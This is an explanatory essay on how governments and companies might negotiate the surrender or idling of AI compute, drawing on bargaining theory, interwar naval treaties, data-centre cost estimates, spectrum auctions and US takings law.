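# Negotiating the surrender of AI compute or capabilities

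## What parties would give up, and why agreeing is hard

In an agreement to surrender AI compute or capabilities, a government or company gives up some of its means of building or running AI, or accepts limits on them, and gets something in return, such as money, access to technology, protection from attack, or the same restraint from a rival. "Compute" is the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models, which in practice means specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and the power they use. American and Chinese organisations hold most of it, so most proposals concern those two governments and a small number of companies.

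People want such agreements for different reasons, which affect what they ask for. Some think that very capable AI would escape its makers' control, and want the work to stop. Others want pacing, a deliberate slowing of the most advanced development that doesn't have to end in a halt. Still others worry about what a rival's army or hackers would do with a lead. People who fear a rival would be happy to see its chips go to someone else, but that wouldn't satisfy those who fear the technology, who want the chips switched off no matter who owns them.

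Nearly all of the theory comes from outside AI research, from economists who studied haggling over a price and political scientists who studied why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

### What can change hands, and how

A party can surrender chips, data-centre time, large training runs, finished models, or a particular capability or line of research. Chips are the easiest to bargain over because they are physical objects that an inspector can count, only a few factories make the best ones, and large numbers of them need buildings and power lines that are hard to hide. Negotiators can measure a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. But chips lose value with age, because each new generation does more work for the same electricity. A party that hands over chips near the end of their useful life gives up little,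 and if talks last two years, the chips under negotiation will be worth less by the end than they were at the start.

A party that gives up data-centre time keeps its chips but leaves them idle or lets someone else decide what they do. It can't recover the computing time lost in an idle month, but it can switch the machines back on the next month. The surrender is therefore easy to reverse, which worries the buyer but reassures the seller, who can restart the machines if the payments stop.

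A limit on training runs would forbid any run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. The holder of the chips would keep all its hardware and most of its business. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, so a fixed limit restrains them less each year. Inspection is also harder, because inspectors must find out what the chips have been used for as well as where they are.

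Nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy of a trained model. The model consists of its weights, a file of numbers that is easy to copy, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. A company could delete the file in front of inspectors and hand over the disks, but still have a copy on a drive in a safe. How much a buyer will pay for the surrender therefore depends on how far it believes the company's promise that no copies remain. Giving up a capability or a line of research is even harder to prove. A company can withdraw a model that breaks into computer networks, or disband the team that built it, but the team's members keep their knowledge.

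How a party surrenders compute or capabilities matters as much as what it surrenders. A cap sets a maximum. A freeze holds everyone at their present level, which suits whoever is ahead. A fixed ratio ties one party's holding to the other's without limiting the total. Destruction eliminates the asset, a transfer gives it to someone else, and shared custody prevents either party from using it without the other. Destruction and transfer can look the same to the party giving something up but affect the balance between rivals quite differently. If one country has 60 units of compute and its rival has 40, destroying ten of the leader's units leaves it ahead by 50 to 40, while transferring them to the rival leaves both with 50.

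Real deals mix these forms. At the opening of the Washington naval conference in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers stop building capital ships (the largest warships), scrap specified existing ones, and hold their fleets to a ratio, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. The powers signed a treaty on those lines. According to *United States Cryptologic History*, a series on the history of American codebreaking, Britain and Japan then built up to their limits in the restricted classes and added many ships in the unregulated ones, especially cruisers. The United States was free to do the same but would not spend the money, so the ratio of British, American and Japanese naval strength went from the agreed 5-5-3 to almost 5-4-3. A cap on AI training runs that did not limit the running of models would invite a similar shift, with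 developers moving their chips from training models to running them.

### The price of a surrender

Suppose an asset, such as a stock of chips, is worth 100 to its holder, and its surrender is worth 160 to a buyer. Estimating such values is a separate problem. The holder's reservation price, the least it will accept, is 100, and the buyer's, the most it will pay, is 160. The prices between these two make up the bargaining range, and any of them leaves both parties better off than no deal. If the holder's reservation price is higher than the buyer's, the range is empty and no agreement is possible.

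The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two reasonable bargainers would settle on the terms that maximise the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. At a price of *P*, the seller gains *P* − 100 and the buyer gains 160 − *P*. A price of 110 gives gains of 10 and 50, with a product of 500. A price of 120 gives gains of 20 and 40, with a product of 800. The product reaches its maximum of 900 at a price of 130, where each side gains 30. Nash derived the rule from conditions such as that no gain should go to waste and that parties in identical positions should get identical shares. The rule gives an equal split of the money when each extra unit is worth the same to a side however much it already has.

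The price depends heavily on each party's outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail. If the holder finds another customer who would pay 120 to use its chips, its outside option rises to 120 and the Nash price to 140. If the buyer can protect itself another way for 130, it will pay no more than that for the surrender, and the price drops to 115. Both sides therefore have reason to improve their outside options before negotiating. When a bigger data centre would improve a party's outside option, the prospect of a deal to limit compute can itself lead that party to build more.

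Doubt about whether the surrender is real narrows the range of prices both sides would accept. If the buyer thinks the surrender is real with probability 0.7, it will pay at most 0.7 × 160, or 112, and the range shrinks from 60 to 12. If the probability falls below 0.625, the buyer's limit drops below 100, which is too low for an honest seller. A dishonest seller that keeps a copy loses nothing, so it would accept 90 or even 40. A buyer that lowers its offer to allow for cheating may therefore drive away honest sellers, and then has good reason to distrust any seller that accepts.

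The seller may also doubt that the buyer will pay. If it trusts only 80% of the promised payments to arrive, it must ask for 125 to expect 100. The buyer will pay at most 112, so the deal fails. It fails because the buyer intends to pay in full but cannot prove it. A buyer that secretly planned to pay only four-fifths of the price could promise up to 140.

The two doubts compound. If *q* is the buyer's trust in the surrender and *r* is the seller's trust in the payment, a deal needs *q* × *r* to be at least 100/160, or 0.625. Here the product is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is too low. Raising the buyer's trust to 0.8 brings the product to 0.64 and makes a deal possible again, at a price between 125 and 128. Verification, meaning checks on whether a party is keeping to its obligations, raises *q*, though somebody must bear the cost of the checks. Having a third party hold the money raises *r*.

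### What the other side will not reveal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two countries would ever fight when both know that fighting is costly. In Fearon's example, two people can agree to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to either. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31. More generally, if A wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs are *c*A and *c*B (as shares of what is at stake), both prefer any division that gives A between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B to war, a range as wide as the two costs added together. A race to build powerful AI is also expensive and risky for everyone in it, which raises the same question of what stops the racers from agreeing on the likely result instead of racing.

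Fearon considers private information, commitment problems and indivisible goods as possible reasons why states fight instead of reaching a deal, and finds the last least convincing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies these explanations to AI and concludes that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

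Private information makes agreement harder by making both sides too optimistic about winning. If each of the two people in the $100 game is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. With costs of $20 each, the range of splits that both would accept disappears only when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 140% or more. As Fearon points out, rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement requires one party to know something the other does not, as an AI company with an unreleased model does.

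Parties can't settle this by simply telling each other what terms they would accept, because each has reason to exaggerate and everyone knows it. Suppose chips are worth 160 to a buyer, who thinks the holder is equally likely to accept 100 or to need 150. An offer of 150 always succeeds and leaves the buyer a gain of 10. An offer of 100 succeeds half the time and leaves a gain of 60, for an average of 30. The buyer therefore offers 100, and half the time loses a deal that would have benefited both sides. A holder who needs 150 can't prevent this by saying so, because a holder who needs 100 would say the same. Fearon proves a version of this for two states in which one makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Letting the other state announce its costs of war beforehand changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. Proving one's strength may also backfire, because explaining how one plans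 to win can make winning less likely.

The Washington talks are a rare case in which one side knew the least the other would accept. Japan was holding out for a 10 to 7 ratio in capital ships against both the United States and Britain. On 28 November 1921 Tokyo authorised its delegation by telegram to accept 10 to 6 if pressed. Herbert Yardley's small American codebreaking office in New York had decoded and translated the message by 2 December. As *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* tells it, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes then had only to keep pressing, and Japan gave way about a week later. Yardley compared it to having seen an opponent's face-down card in poker. The final ratio, NSA records show, was 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy.

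*United States Cryptologic History* notes that the same ratio might have emerged without the codebreaking, since Britain and the United States both demanded it from strong positions, and the *New York Times* had guessed the lowest ratio Japan would accept without any codebreakers. The agreement also wasn't a bad one for Japan. It was the weakest of the three naval powers and would have fallen much further behind if everyone had gone on building, and it scrapped far fewer ships than the other two.

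Japan also obtained a side payment, a benefit given to a party in return for accepting a limit. In exchange for Japan accepting the lower ratio, Britain and the United States agreed to restrict the defences of their forward bases in the western Pacific. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes accepted because he believed, rightly, that Congress would never fund such bases in peacetime. This was close to an ideal side payment, because Washington gave up almost nothing to provide something Tokyo valued highly.

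Knowing the other side's position does not guarantee a deal, either. British codebreakers were reading the main American and Japanese systems during the Geneva naval conference of 1927, but the talks still collapsed. Britain offered to extend the 5-5-3 ratio to every class of warship, but at a tonnage that no American government would pay for. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, makes a similar point about 1939. The British government was unsure what Hitler wanted at the start of the decade. It went to war after it had become fairly confident that it knew, and had decided that it was unwilling to satisfy him. If better information can make war more likely, ignorance cannot be the only obstacle to agreement.

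### Promises that will not hold

Even when both sides are honest and well informed, they face a commitment problem if one of them will later have reason to break a promise that both would now like it to keep. Suppose the holder destroys its chips today in exchange for ten yearly payments of 13, which add up to the Nash price of 130. By next year the buyer has what it wanted and the holder has nothing left to withhold, so the buyer has reason to stop paying. If the buyer is a great power, no court can force it to continue, as one could with a company.

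Fearon's main example is a country that is about to grow stronger. Its neighbour would happily keep today's terms forever, and the rising country may sincerely offer them. But once the rising country is stronger, it will be able to demand more, and the neighbour will have to give in. So the neighbour may attack now. Fearon argues that it does so to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. German leaders in 1914 saw Russia's growing army in roughly this way, and they could not have relied on a pledge by Russia to limit its aims in the Balkans for decades.

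One solution is for the rising country to give up part of what is making it stronger. Fearon observes that it can have a real incentive to do so, since this may prevent an attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take compensating gains for this reason. Similarly, a country about to pull far ahead in AI might sensibly surrender chips in return only for not being attacked. But this works only if the country can reliably transfer or remove the source of its power, which is far easier with chips than with model weights.

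Powell shows that one condition lies behind several kinds of commitment problem. Let *B* be the value of everything the two sides will have to divide from now on. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what each could secure for itself by fighting, and let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining breaks down when

*δM*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)].

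The left side is the growth in what the rising party can take by force, and the right side is the surplus, the amount that peace saves. If the growth exceeds the surplus, the rising party cannot credibly promise the other party enough to keep it from acting first.

In a simple case where war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake and both sides care a great deal about the future, the condition is met only if the rising side's chance of victory jumps by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) in a single period. That threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the stakes, and 100 points, which is impossible to exceed, if it destroys half. The speed of the rise matters because, with a fifth at risk, a 40-point rise meets the condition if it happens in one period but not if it is spread evenly over ten. People who expect abrupt advances in AI therefore have a reason to worry about bargaining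 that people who expect gradual advances do not.

Powell also describes two routes to conflict that have less to do with growth abroad. A faction in power may reject a settlement that is good for the country if signing it would make the faction lose office. Deterring a threat indefinitely can also cost more than eliminating it once. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the permanent expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. An AI agreement that leaves both sides able to resume at short notice would create a similar continuing expense.

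Fearon's third reason that bargaining can fail is that some goods seem impossible to divide. His example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which helped start the Franco-Prussian war. Being first to build a superintelligent system can look indivisible in the same way. Fearon argues that the parties can usually get around this by adding money, linking the issue to others, or taking turns. Powell argues that an agreement better than war always exists. If war would give A the prize with probability *p*, a lottery with the same odds gives both sides the same chances and destroys nothing. But the loser of the lottery can still fight, so Powell treats indivisibility as another commitment problem, which reduces Fearon's three reasons to two.

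### When the thing surrendered is itself power

Giving up compute may weaken a party in the next round of talks more than paying money would, because chips are among the things that make a country or company strong. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) studied this problem with territory as the example. In each period, one state proposes a division of the land. The other accepts it or fights, and its chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the period before, so any land conceded to it now makes it stronger in the next period.

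In Fearon's model, the weaker state gives up land gradually rather than fighting at the start, provided that land can be divided as finely as one likes and that small transfers change the odds of victory only slightly. Each period, the stronger state takes a slice small enough that the weaker state prefers losing it to fighting. Suppose the odds of winning equal the share of land held, each period counts for 90% of the one before, and war would do the weaker state as much harm as losing the use of all the land for one period. Then each slice is 1% of the total. If land had no effect on power, the stronger state could demand 10% at once and no more after that. The effect on future power makes the weaker state resist larger demands, so the concessions are smaller but continue period after period.

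How a series of concessions ends depends on how steeply power rises with resources. If a small gain in resources greatly improves a side's odds of winning, the side that starts behind gradually loses nearly everything. If the effect is weak, concessions lead towards a rough balance and then stop. Nobody knows which case applies to compute, so a negotiator asked to give up a tenth of a country's chips can't tell which outcome to expect.

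Sudden jumps in military power change the result. If one small concession carries a large military advantage, as a mountain pass or a river crossing might, the side asked to make it may prefer war, because the other side cannot credibly promise not to use the advantage. Fearon suggests that something like this happened in 1939, when Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more. In Fearon's 1996 model, a jump of any size can cause a breakdown if the parties are patient enough. Powell argues that this goes too far, because the model treats war as a one-time loss, which becomes negligible beside an endless future. If war destroys a lasting share of what is at stake, only a large jump causes a breakdown, and the threshold is the *d*/(1 − *d*) given above.

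Chips are easier to bargain over than model weights or capabilities. A country can give up chips a few thousand at a time, and each batch shifts the balance of power a little. But it can only give up the weights of a leading model all at once, and a single capability, such as a way through the other side's network defences, might be worth more than any number of chips.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

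Even if an agreement compensates each party fairly for what it gives up, each must still choose between holding back and secretly racing on. Two simple games describe that choice. In both, the worst result for a party is to hold back alone while the other races. The games differ in which result is best, as the following ranking shows (4 is best).

| Result for one party | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
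| --- | --- | --- |
| It races, the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get an outcome they rank 2 when they could have had one they rank 3. Reassurance doesn't help, because a government that felt certain of its rival's restraint would see an ideal chance for a breakout, a secret or sudden return to the forbidden activity to gain a lead. Cooperation is easier in the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or an assurance game, because each party prefers to hold back if the other does and races only out of fear that the other won't. If the ranks are treated as payoffs, holding back is the better choice once a party thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

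Whether the AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt) depends on what people believe about the technology. Those who think the winner will dominate the loser see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who think the winner will probably lose control of what it has built see a trust dilemma, because winning alone would then be worse than stopping together. Two governments with different beliefs can therefore be playing different games with each other. Fearon doubts that two states in a real stag hunt would fail to cooperate, since talking should be enough.

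The standard remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is repetition, because each side can punish cheating in later rounds. This doesn't work for the two gunslingers in Fearon's example. Each prefers peace to an open gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and whoever is shot first cannot retaliate. In the $100 game, where each side's costs are a fifth of the prize, a first-strike advantage would rule out every peaceful split only if striking first, rather than second, raised a side's chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points. Fearon found no leader reasoning in quite this way, even in July 1914, and thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of splits both sides would accept.

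An AI agreement avoids the gunslingers' position only if it leaves a response window, enough time for the party that kept its word to detect a breakout and counter it before it succeeds. A side that breaks out and is countered in time gets 2, the payoff when both race, instead of 4. If more than half of breakouts are countered in time, cheating yields less on average than the 3 each side gets when both comply, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma.

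Durable agreements can be harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, modelled cooperation as bargaining followed by a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the parties carry out the agreement. The more they care about the future, the easier the agreement is to enforce, as earlier theorists had said. But each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will bind for longer and matter more. For example, the parties would have reason to bargain longer over a chip ratio they expect to last thirty years than over one that will lapse in two.

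## Pricing a surrender: what it would cost to idle a data centre for a year

The earlier examples assumed that a stock of chips was worth 100 to its holder, but a real figure is harder to find. Suppose a government wants a 100-megawatt AI data centre to stand idle for a year, after which the owner may switch it back on. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models the finances of a site of this size filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems. It estimates that the site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity, if each chip rents for $10 an hour and works 70% of the time. Those figures imply about 38,000 chips.

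### What the hardware is worth

One approach is to take the cost of rebuilding the site and subtract something for age. The research organisation Epoch AI puts a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that rate, 100 megawatts would cost $4.4 billion, with $3 billion for computing hardware and $1.4 billion for everything else. Estimates vary a good deal. Bernstein analysts estimated $35 billion per gigawatt when Nvidia was quoting $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects to need up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

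How to account for the site's age is more contentious. Suppose the site is two years old, its value falls by the same amount every year, and everything except the computing hardware lasts 14 years. The result then depends on how long the hardware lasts.

| Assumed life of the hardware | Value of the two-year-old site | Value lost over the next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
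| 4 years | $2.7 billion | $0.85 billion |
| 6 years | $3.2 billion | $0.6 billion |

Fortune (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies depreciate their chips over roughly five or six years. According to National Law Review, the investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is more realistic, while Nvidia defends four to six. In 2025, Amazon shortened its assumed lifespan for some servers, while Meta lengthened its own.

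An owner negotiating compensation would have reason to argue for whichever useful life of the chips raised the payment. It would say six years if it were giving up the site for good, because the chips would then have more value left, and three years if it were only switching them off for a year, because they would then lose more of their value in that year. The buyer can at least compare the claim with the useful life the owner reports to its shareholders.

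All of this assumes that chips lose value as they age, but in 2026 some didn't. Used B200s, the chips inside a GB200, were selling at 158% of their launch price about a year after they began shipping, according to Silicon Data figures reported in 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026). A government that offered the owner book value for such chips would be offering far less than their second-hand price.

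The cost of replacing destroyed chips also depends on where their owner is. Washington bans the export of Nvidia's B300 chip to China, where sellers in November 2026 were offering servers containing it for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). So if an American and a Chinese company each destroyed a thousand B300s, the Chinese company would need several times as much money to replace them.

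### The income an idle site would lose

An owner would probably object that it bought the chips to make money, and that the buyer should pay for the lost income. At 70% use, 38,000 chips supply about 233 million chip-hours a year. The implied rental price of a B200 was $9.52 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the owner would lose $2.2 billion in rent. Idling the site would save on electricity, but only about $60 million at the power price and usage that Epoch AI assumes.

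The estimated loss depends heavily on the date and the choice of price index. 金融界 gives a B200 rent of about $5.61 an hour outside the largest clouds in August, which would put the loss at $1.3 billion. Measures differ even for the same chip in the same month. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The high rents of November may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and SpaceX cut its rent for chips of the B200's generation from $15.50 an hour to about $11, according to Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). A contract could avoid some of the argument by tying the payment to a named index, so that neither side has to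 guess next year's rent.

Lost rent is much higher than a year's depreciation because chips are scarce. Epoch AI estimates the full yearly cost of owning and running a site, including the cost of capital, at $8.5 million per megawatt. For 100 megawatts that is $850 million, or about $3.65 for each hour a chip works. Rent of $9.52 an hour is more than two and a half times that cost. If supply catches up with demand, competition should push rents down towards costs, and the two methods would then give similar answers.

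An AI company that runs its own models on its own chips might report a different loss. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens, the units of text by which companies sell the use of their models, fell sharply. The company's lost sales could therefore be smaller than the rent on the same chips. But it could have rented the chips to someone else, so the rent is still a fair measure of what it gave up, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues use it that way.

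These figures assume that only one site stops. If every owner idled a quarter of its chips and rents rose by a third, no owner would lose revenue, because three-quarters of the chips would earn four-thirds of the old rent, and customers would bear the cost. Whether rents would rise that much depends on how badly customers need the chips. But an owner could lose far less under an industry-wide limit than the single-site figures for its data centres add up to, so a buyer who pays site by site may be overpaying.

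### Why a late opening costs less than a halt

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening the site a year late would cost its owner $543 million, about 5.5% of a total value of roughly $10 billion. That is only about a quarter of the more than $2 billion the site would have earned in the missed year. A delay of three months would cost $178 million, six months $353 million and eighteen months $877 million.

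A late opening delays the costs as well as the income. Chips make up most of the cost and usually arrive last, so the owner of a delayed site hasn't yet paid for them. When the site opens, it can have chips as new as any on the market, with a full working life ahead of them, so the owner receives nearly the same profit a year later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discount future money at 6% a year. At that rate, delaying $10 billion by a year lowers its present value by about $570 million, which accounts for nearly all of their estimate.

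A halt in mid-life is different because the owner has already bought the chips, which will sit unused while newer ones come out. Suppose the site would earn $2.2 billion in its first year and 30% less in each year after that, and that the owner replaces the chips after four years, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume. Its yearly income would be $2.2 billion, $1.5 billion, $1.1 billion and $0.75 billion. A halt in the first year would therefore cost the owner $2.2 billion, and a halt in the fourth about a third as much. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) argues that a chip's earning power is concentrated early in its life, and that no large cloud company's depreciation schedule reflects this.

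Running the chips for a fifth year would not make up for the lost one, because they would earn only about $0.5 billion in that year and would take up power and space that new chips could use to earn much more. The chips would probably last that long. Zeoli notes that Google ran one model of chip for nine years before retiring it, and that a research cluster with 608 H100s replaced them at a rate of less than 1% a year.

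| Method | What it counts | Cost of one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late opening | The whole project, moved back a year | $0.54 billion |
| Depreciation | The fall in value of a two-year-old site | $0.6–1.1 billion |
| Lost income | Rent on a new site's chips | $1.3–2.2 billion |

Paying companies to open new sites late would be cheaper than paying them to idle running ones, but it may not reduce the world's total compute. The chips meant for a delayed site have not been delivered, so the manufacturer can sell them to somebody else. The price advantage may also shrink. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that companies will increasingly commit to fixed delivery dates, in which case the chips for a delayed site would age in a warehouse much as they would in an idle data centre.

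### What a lead is worth

None of these figures includes the value of the owner's competitive position. A company that trains its own models uses its chips to build the next model, which attracts customers and helps build the one after that. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this compounding as one reason delays hurt, but they price each chip-hour at the market rent and don't estimate the compounding separately.

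Suppose a company expects its lead to be worth $20 billion and thinks idling the site for a year would give a rival a 30% chance of overtaking it. That risk adds $6 billion to the minimum payment it would accept, nearly three times the lost rent. Money paid afterwards can't restore the lead, because the rival keeps whatever it discovered in the meantime. Market prices don't help estimate this loss, whereas the United States could check what power stations paid for fuel when it bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads.

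If the rival idles too, most of the $6 billion disappears. So it can be much cheaper to pay two rivals to stop together than to pay one to stop alone, even though the buyer has to compensate for twice as many chips. This is a strong argument for joint limits, provided each company believes the other has stopped, since any doubt would bring back part of the $6 billion.

### What the buyer is paying for

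A buyer that fears the technology wants a lower chance of catastrophe, not the chips or the rent. The economist Charles Jones has estimated what that is worth in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from choices such as how much extra pay people demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. US agencies use about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US yearly output per head. If that danger falls sometime in the next twenty years, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year.

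That calculation assumes that the money would remove the risk completely. Jones also models spending that reduces the risk only partly, by an uncertain amount, and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can still be justified, even when future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion, enough to pay the lost rent of more than 130 sites like this one.

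Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $2.2 billion to idle one data centre for a year would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the chance of everyone dying by one in 1.5 million. It may not reduce the risk by even that much, though, if the data centre's customers move to another.

The $10 million is also open to doubt, because it comes from people's choices about tiny risks to themselves, and nobody knows whether it carries over to a shared risk of 1% or more. The calculation also leaves out what society would lose by slowing AI down. Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), weighs that loss against the risk and finds that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on how quickly extra income stops making people better off. If it stops quickly, faster growth can't justify much risk. But if AI would also cure diseases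 and lengthen lives, people should accept considerably more risk, since they'd be trading one chance of death against another. A government that counted those benefits would pay less for an idle year, and might pay nothing.

### Getting owners to reveal their price

Each owner knows its own contracts, costs and plans better than a government does, and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. A reverse auction, in which sellers compete by accepting lower prices, can get owners to reveal the truth. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held a very large one in 2016–17 to get television stations to give up airwaves that mobile phone companies could use.

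The FCC offered each station a high opening price and lowered it round by round. In each round, a station could stay in the auction or leave and keep broadcasting, perhaps on a different channel. Before each reduction, software checked whether the station would still fit into the channels left for television. If it wouldn't, the FCC stopped lowering that station's price and bought it out. The owner of a single station has no reason to bluff, because it misses a profitable sale if it leaves while the price is above what it needs, and sells at a loss if it stays in after the price falls below that.

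At first the FCC tried to clear 126 megahertz of spectrum. The stations' prices came to $86.4 billion, but the phone companies bid only about $23 billion. The FCC reduced its target three times, to 84 megahertz, and then paid 175 stations $10.05 billion and collected $19.8 billion from the phone companies. More than $7 billion went to the US Treasury. Clearing a third less spectrum cost 88% less because the FCC no longer needed the stations that were hardest to replace. A government paying data centres to sit idle should likewise expect the last few sites to cost far more than the rest.

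The same method would work less well for AI because so few companies own the chips. Suppose five sites would lose $0.6, $0.9, $1.3, $1.8 and $2.5 billion by standing idle, and the buyer needs any three. As the price falls, the two most expensive sites leave. The auction stops with three left at $1.8 billion per site, so the buyer pays $5.4 billion. Now suppose one company owns both the $0.6 billion and the $1.3 billion sites. If it keeps the second out of the auction, the price stops at $2.5 billion. The company gains $1.9 billion on one site instead of $1.7 billion on two, and the buyer pays $7.5 billion.

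Economists worried that owners of several TV stations would hold some back from the FCC's spectrum auction to raise the price of the others. Ulrich Doraszelski, Katja Seim, Michael Sinkinson and Peichun Wang found that private equity firms had bought up stations before the auction, and estimated that withholding stations could raise the FCC's costs by about a fifth. Compute ownership is very concentrated, with Google alone holding about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

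The auction could also attract the wrong chips. Owners of old hardware, or of servers they can't rent out, would accept a low price for leaving them switched off. The buyer could avoid paying modern prices for obsolete machines by paying per H100-equivalent, but it would still struggle to tell which chips would have been busy without the deal. If the chips would have sat idle 30% of the time anyway, the buyer should not pay for those hours.

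### One owner, one buyer

An auction also needs sellers who can replace one another. When only one company has what a government wants, that company has nobody to bid against. Suppose a buyer and a single seller each know only their own value for an item, and neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever both would gain, unless an outsider puts in money.

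For example, suppose the seller needs either 100 or 150 and the buyer would pay at most either 110 or 160, with all four combinations equally likely. They should trade unless the seller needs 150 and the buyer's limit is 110. The gains in the other three cases are 10, 60 and 10, so the average gain over all four is 20.

A seller who needs 100 could pretend to need 150. It would still sell half the time, when the buyer's limit is 160, and would then receive at least 150 on average, since a seller who really needed 150 wouldn't accept less. Pretending is therefore worth at least 25 to it (half of 50), so the procedure must let it gain at least that much by telling the truth. By the same reasoning, a buyer whose limit is 160 must also gain at least 25. Each of these types turns up half the time, so honesty requires the two sides to gain 25 between them on average. The trades produce only 20,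 so somebody has to contribute the other 5 or some good deals will fail.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that there are limits to how far a better-designed negotiation can prevent failures like the one in the earlier example, where a buyer offered 100 and lost the deal half the time. A third country or a foundation that wanted a deal between two AI powers could help by subsidising it, even if the deal would be worthwhile to both sides without the money.

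Changing the initial ownership can also help. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who own an asset in roughly equal shares can arrange for it to go to whoever values it most, without an outside subsidy. Each partner might end up either buying or selling, so overstating or understating the asset's value could backfire. This suggests that two countries might find it easier to negotiate over a data centre they already own jointly than over one that only one of them owns.

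### When everyone must join

A limit on AI may be worth very little until the last important developer accepts it. Suppose ten owners would each lose $2 billion by stopping for a year, and a buyer values a complete halt at $50 billion but a partial one at nothing. The owners' losses total $20 billion, so a deal could leave everyone better off. But if the buyer has already paid nine owners $2 billion each, the tenth can demand almost $50 billion, because the buyer can't recover that money and gets nothing unless the tenth agrees. Every owner therefore has a reason to settle last. If they all hold out for $6 billion, the total price is $60 billion, which is more than the halt is worth to the buyer, and the deal collapses.

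The buyer can avoid losing $18 billion on a halt that never happens by making every contract void unless all ten owners sign, but the last owner can still ask for up to $32 billion. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when each party's true cost is private, the chance that any voluntary scheme succeeds can fall towards zero as the number of people who must all agree grows, even if the benefits exceed the costs. Having more sellers helps in an auction where the buyer can choose among them, but here the buyer needs them all, so more sellers make a deal harder.

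It helps a great deal if the buyer needs only nine out of ten owners to agree, because the owners then have to compete. If a station refused to sell, the FCC could also move it to another channel. Congress had given it that power and a $1.75 billion fund for stations' moving costs, so no single station could block the plan by staying where it was. An AI agreement has no obvious equivalent, since a developer that refuses to stop can't be moved somewhere harmless.

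### What US law would pay

In the United States, the government can overcome a hold-out by taking the property. The Fifth Amendment then requires "just compensation", which courts usually define as fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The Supreme Court held in 1910 that compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the taker's gain. An owner therefore couldn't claim a share of the trillions of dollars that a lower risk of catastrophe might be worth by Jones's method. It also couldn't claim the private value it placed on its lead, except for whatever a buyer of the site would pay for that lead.

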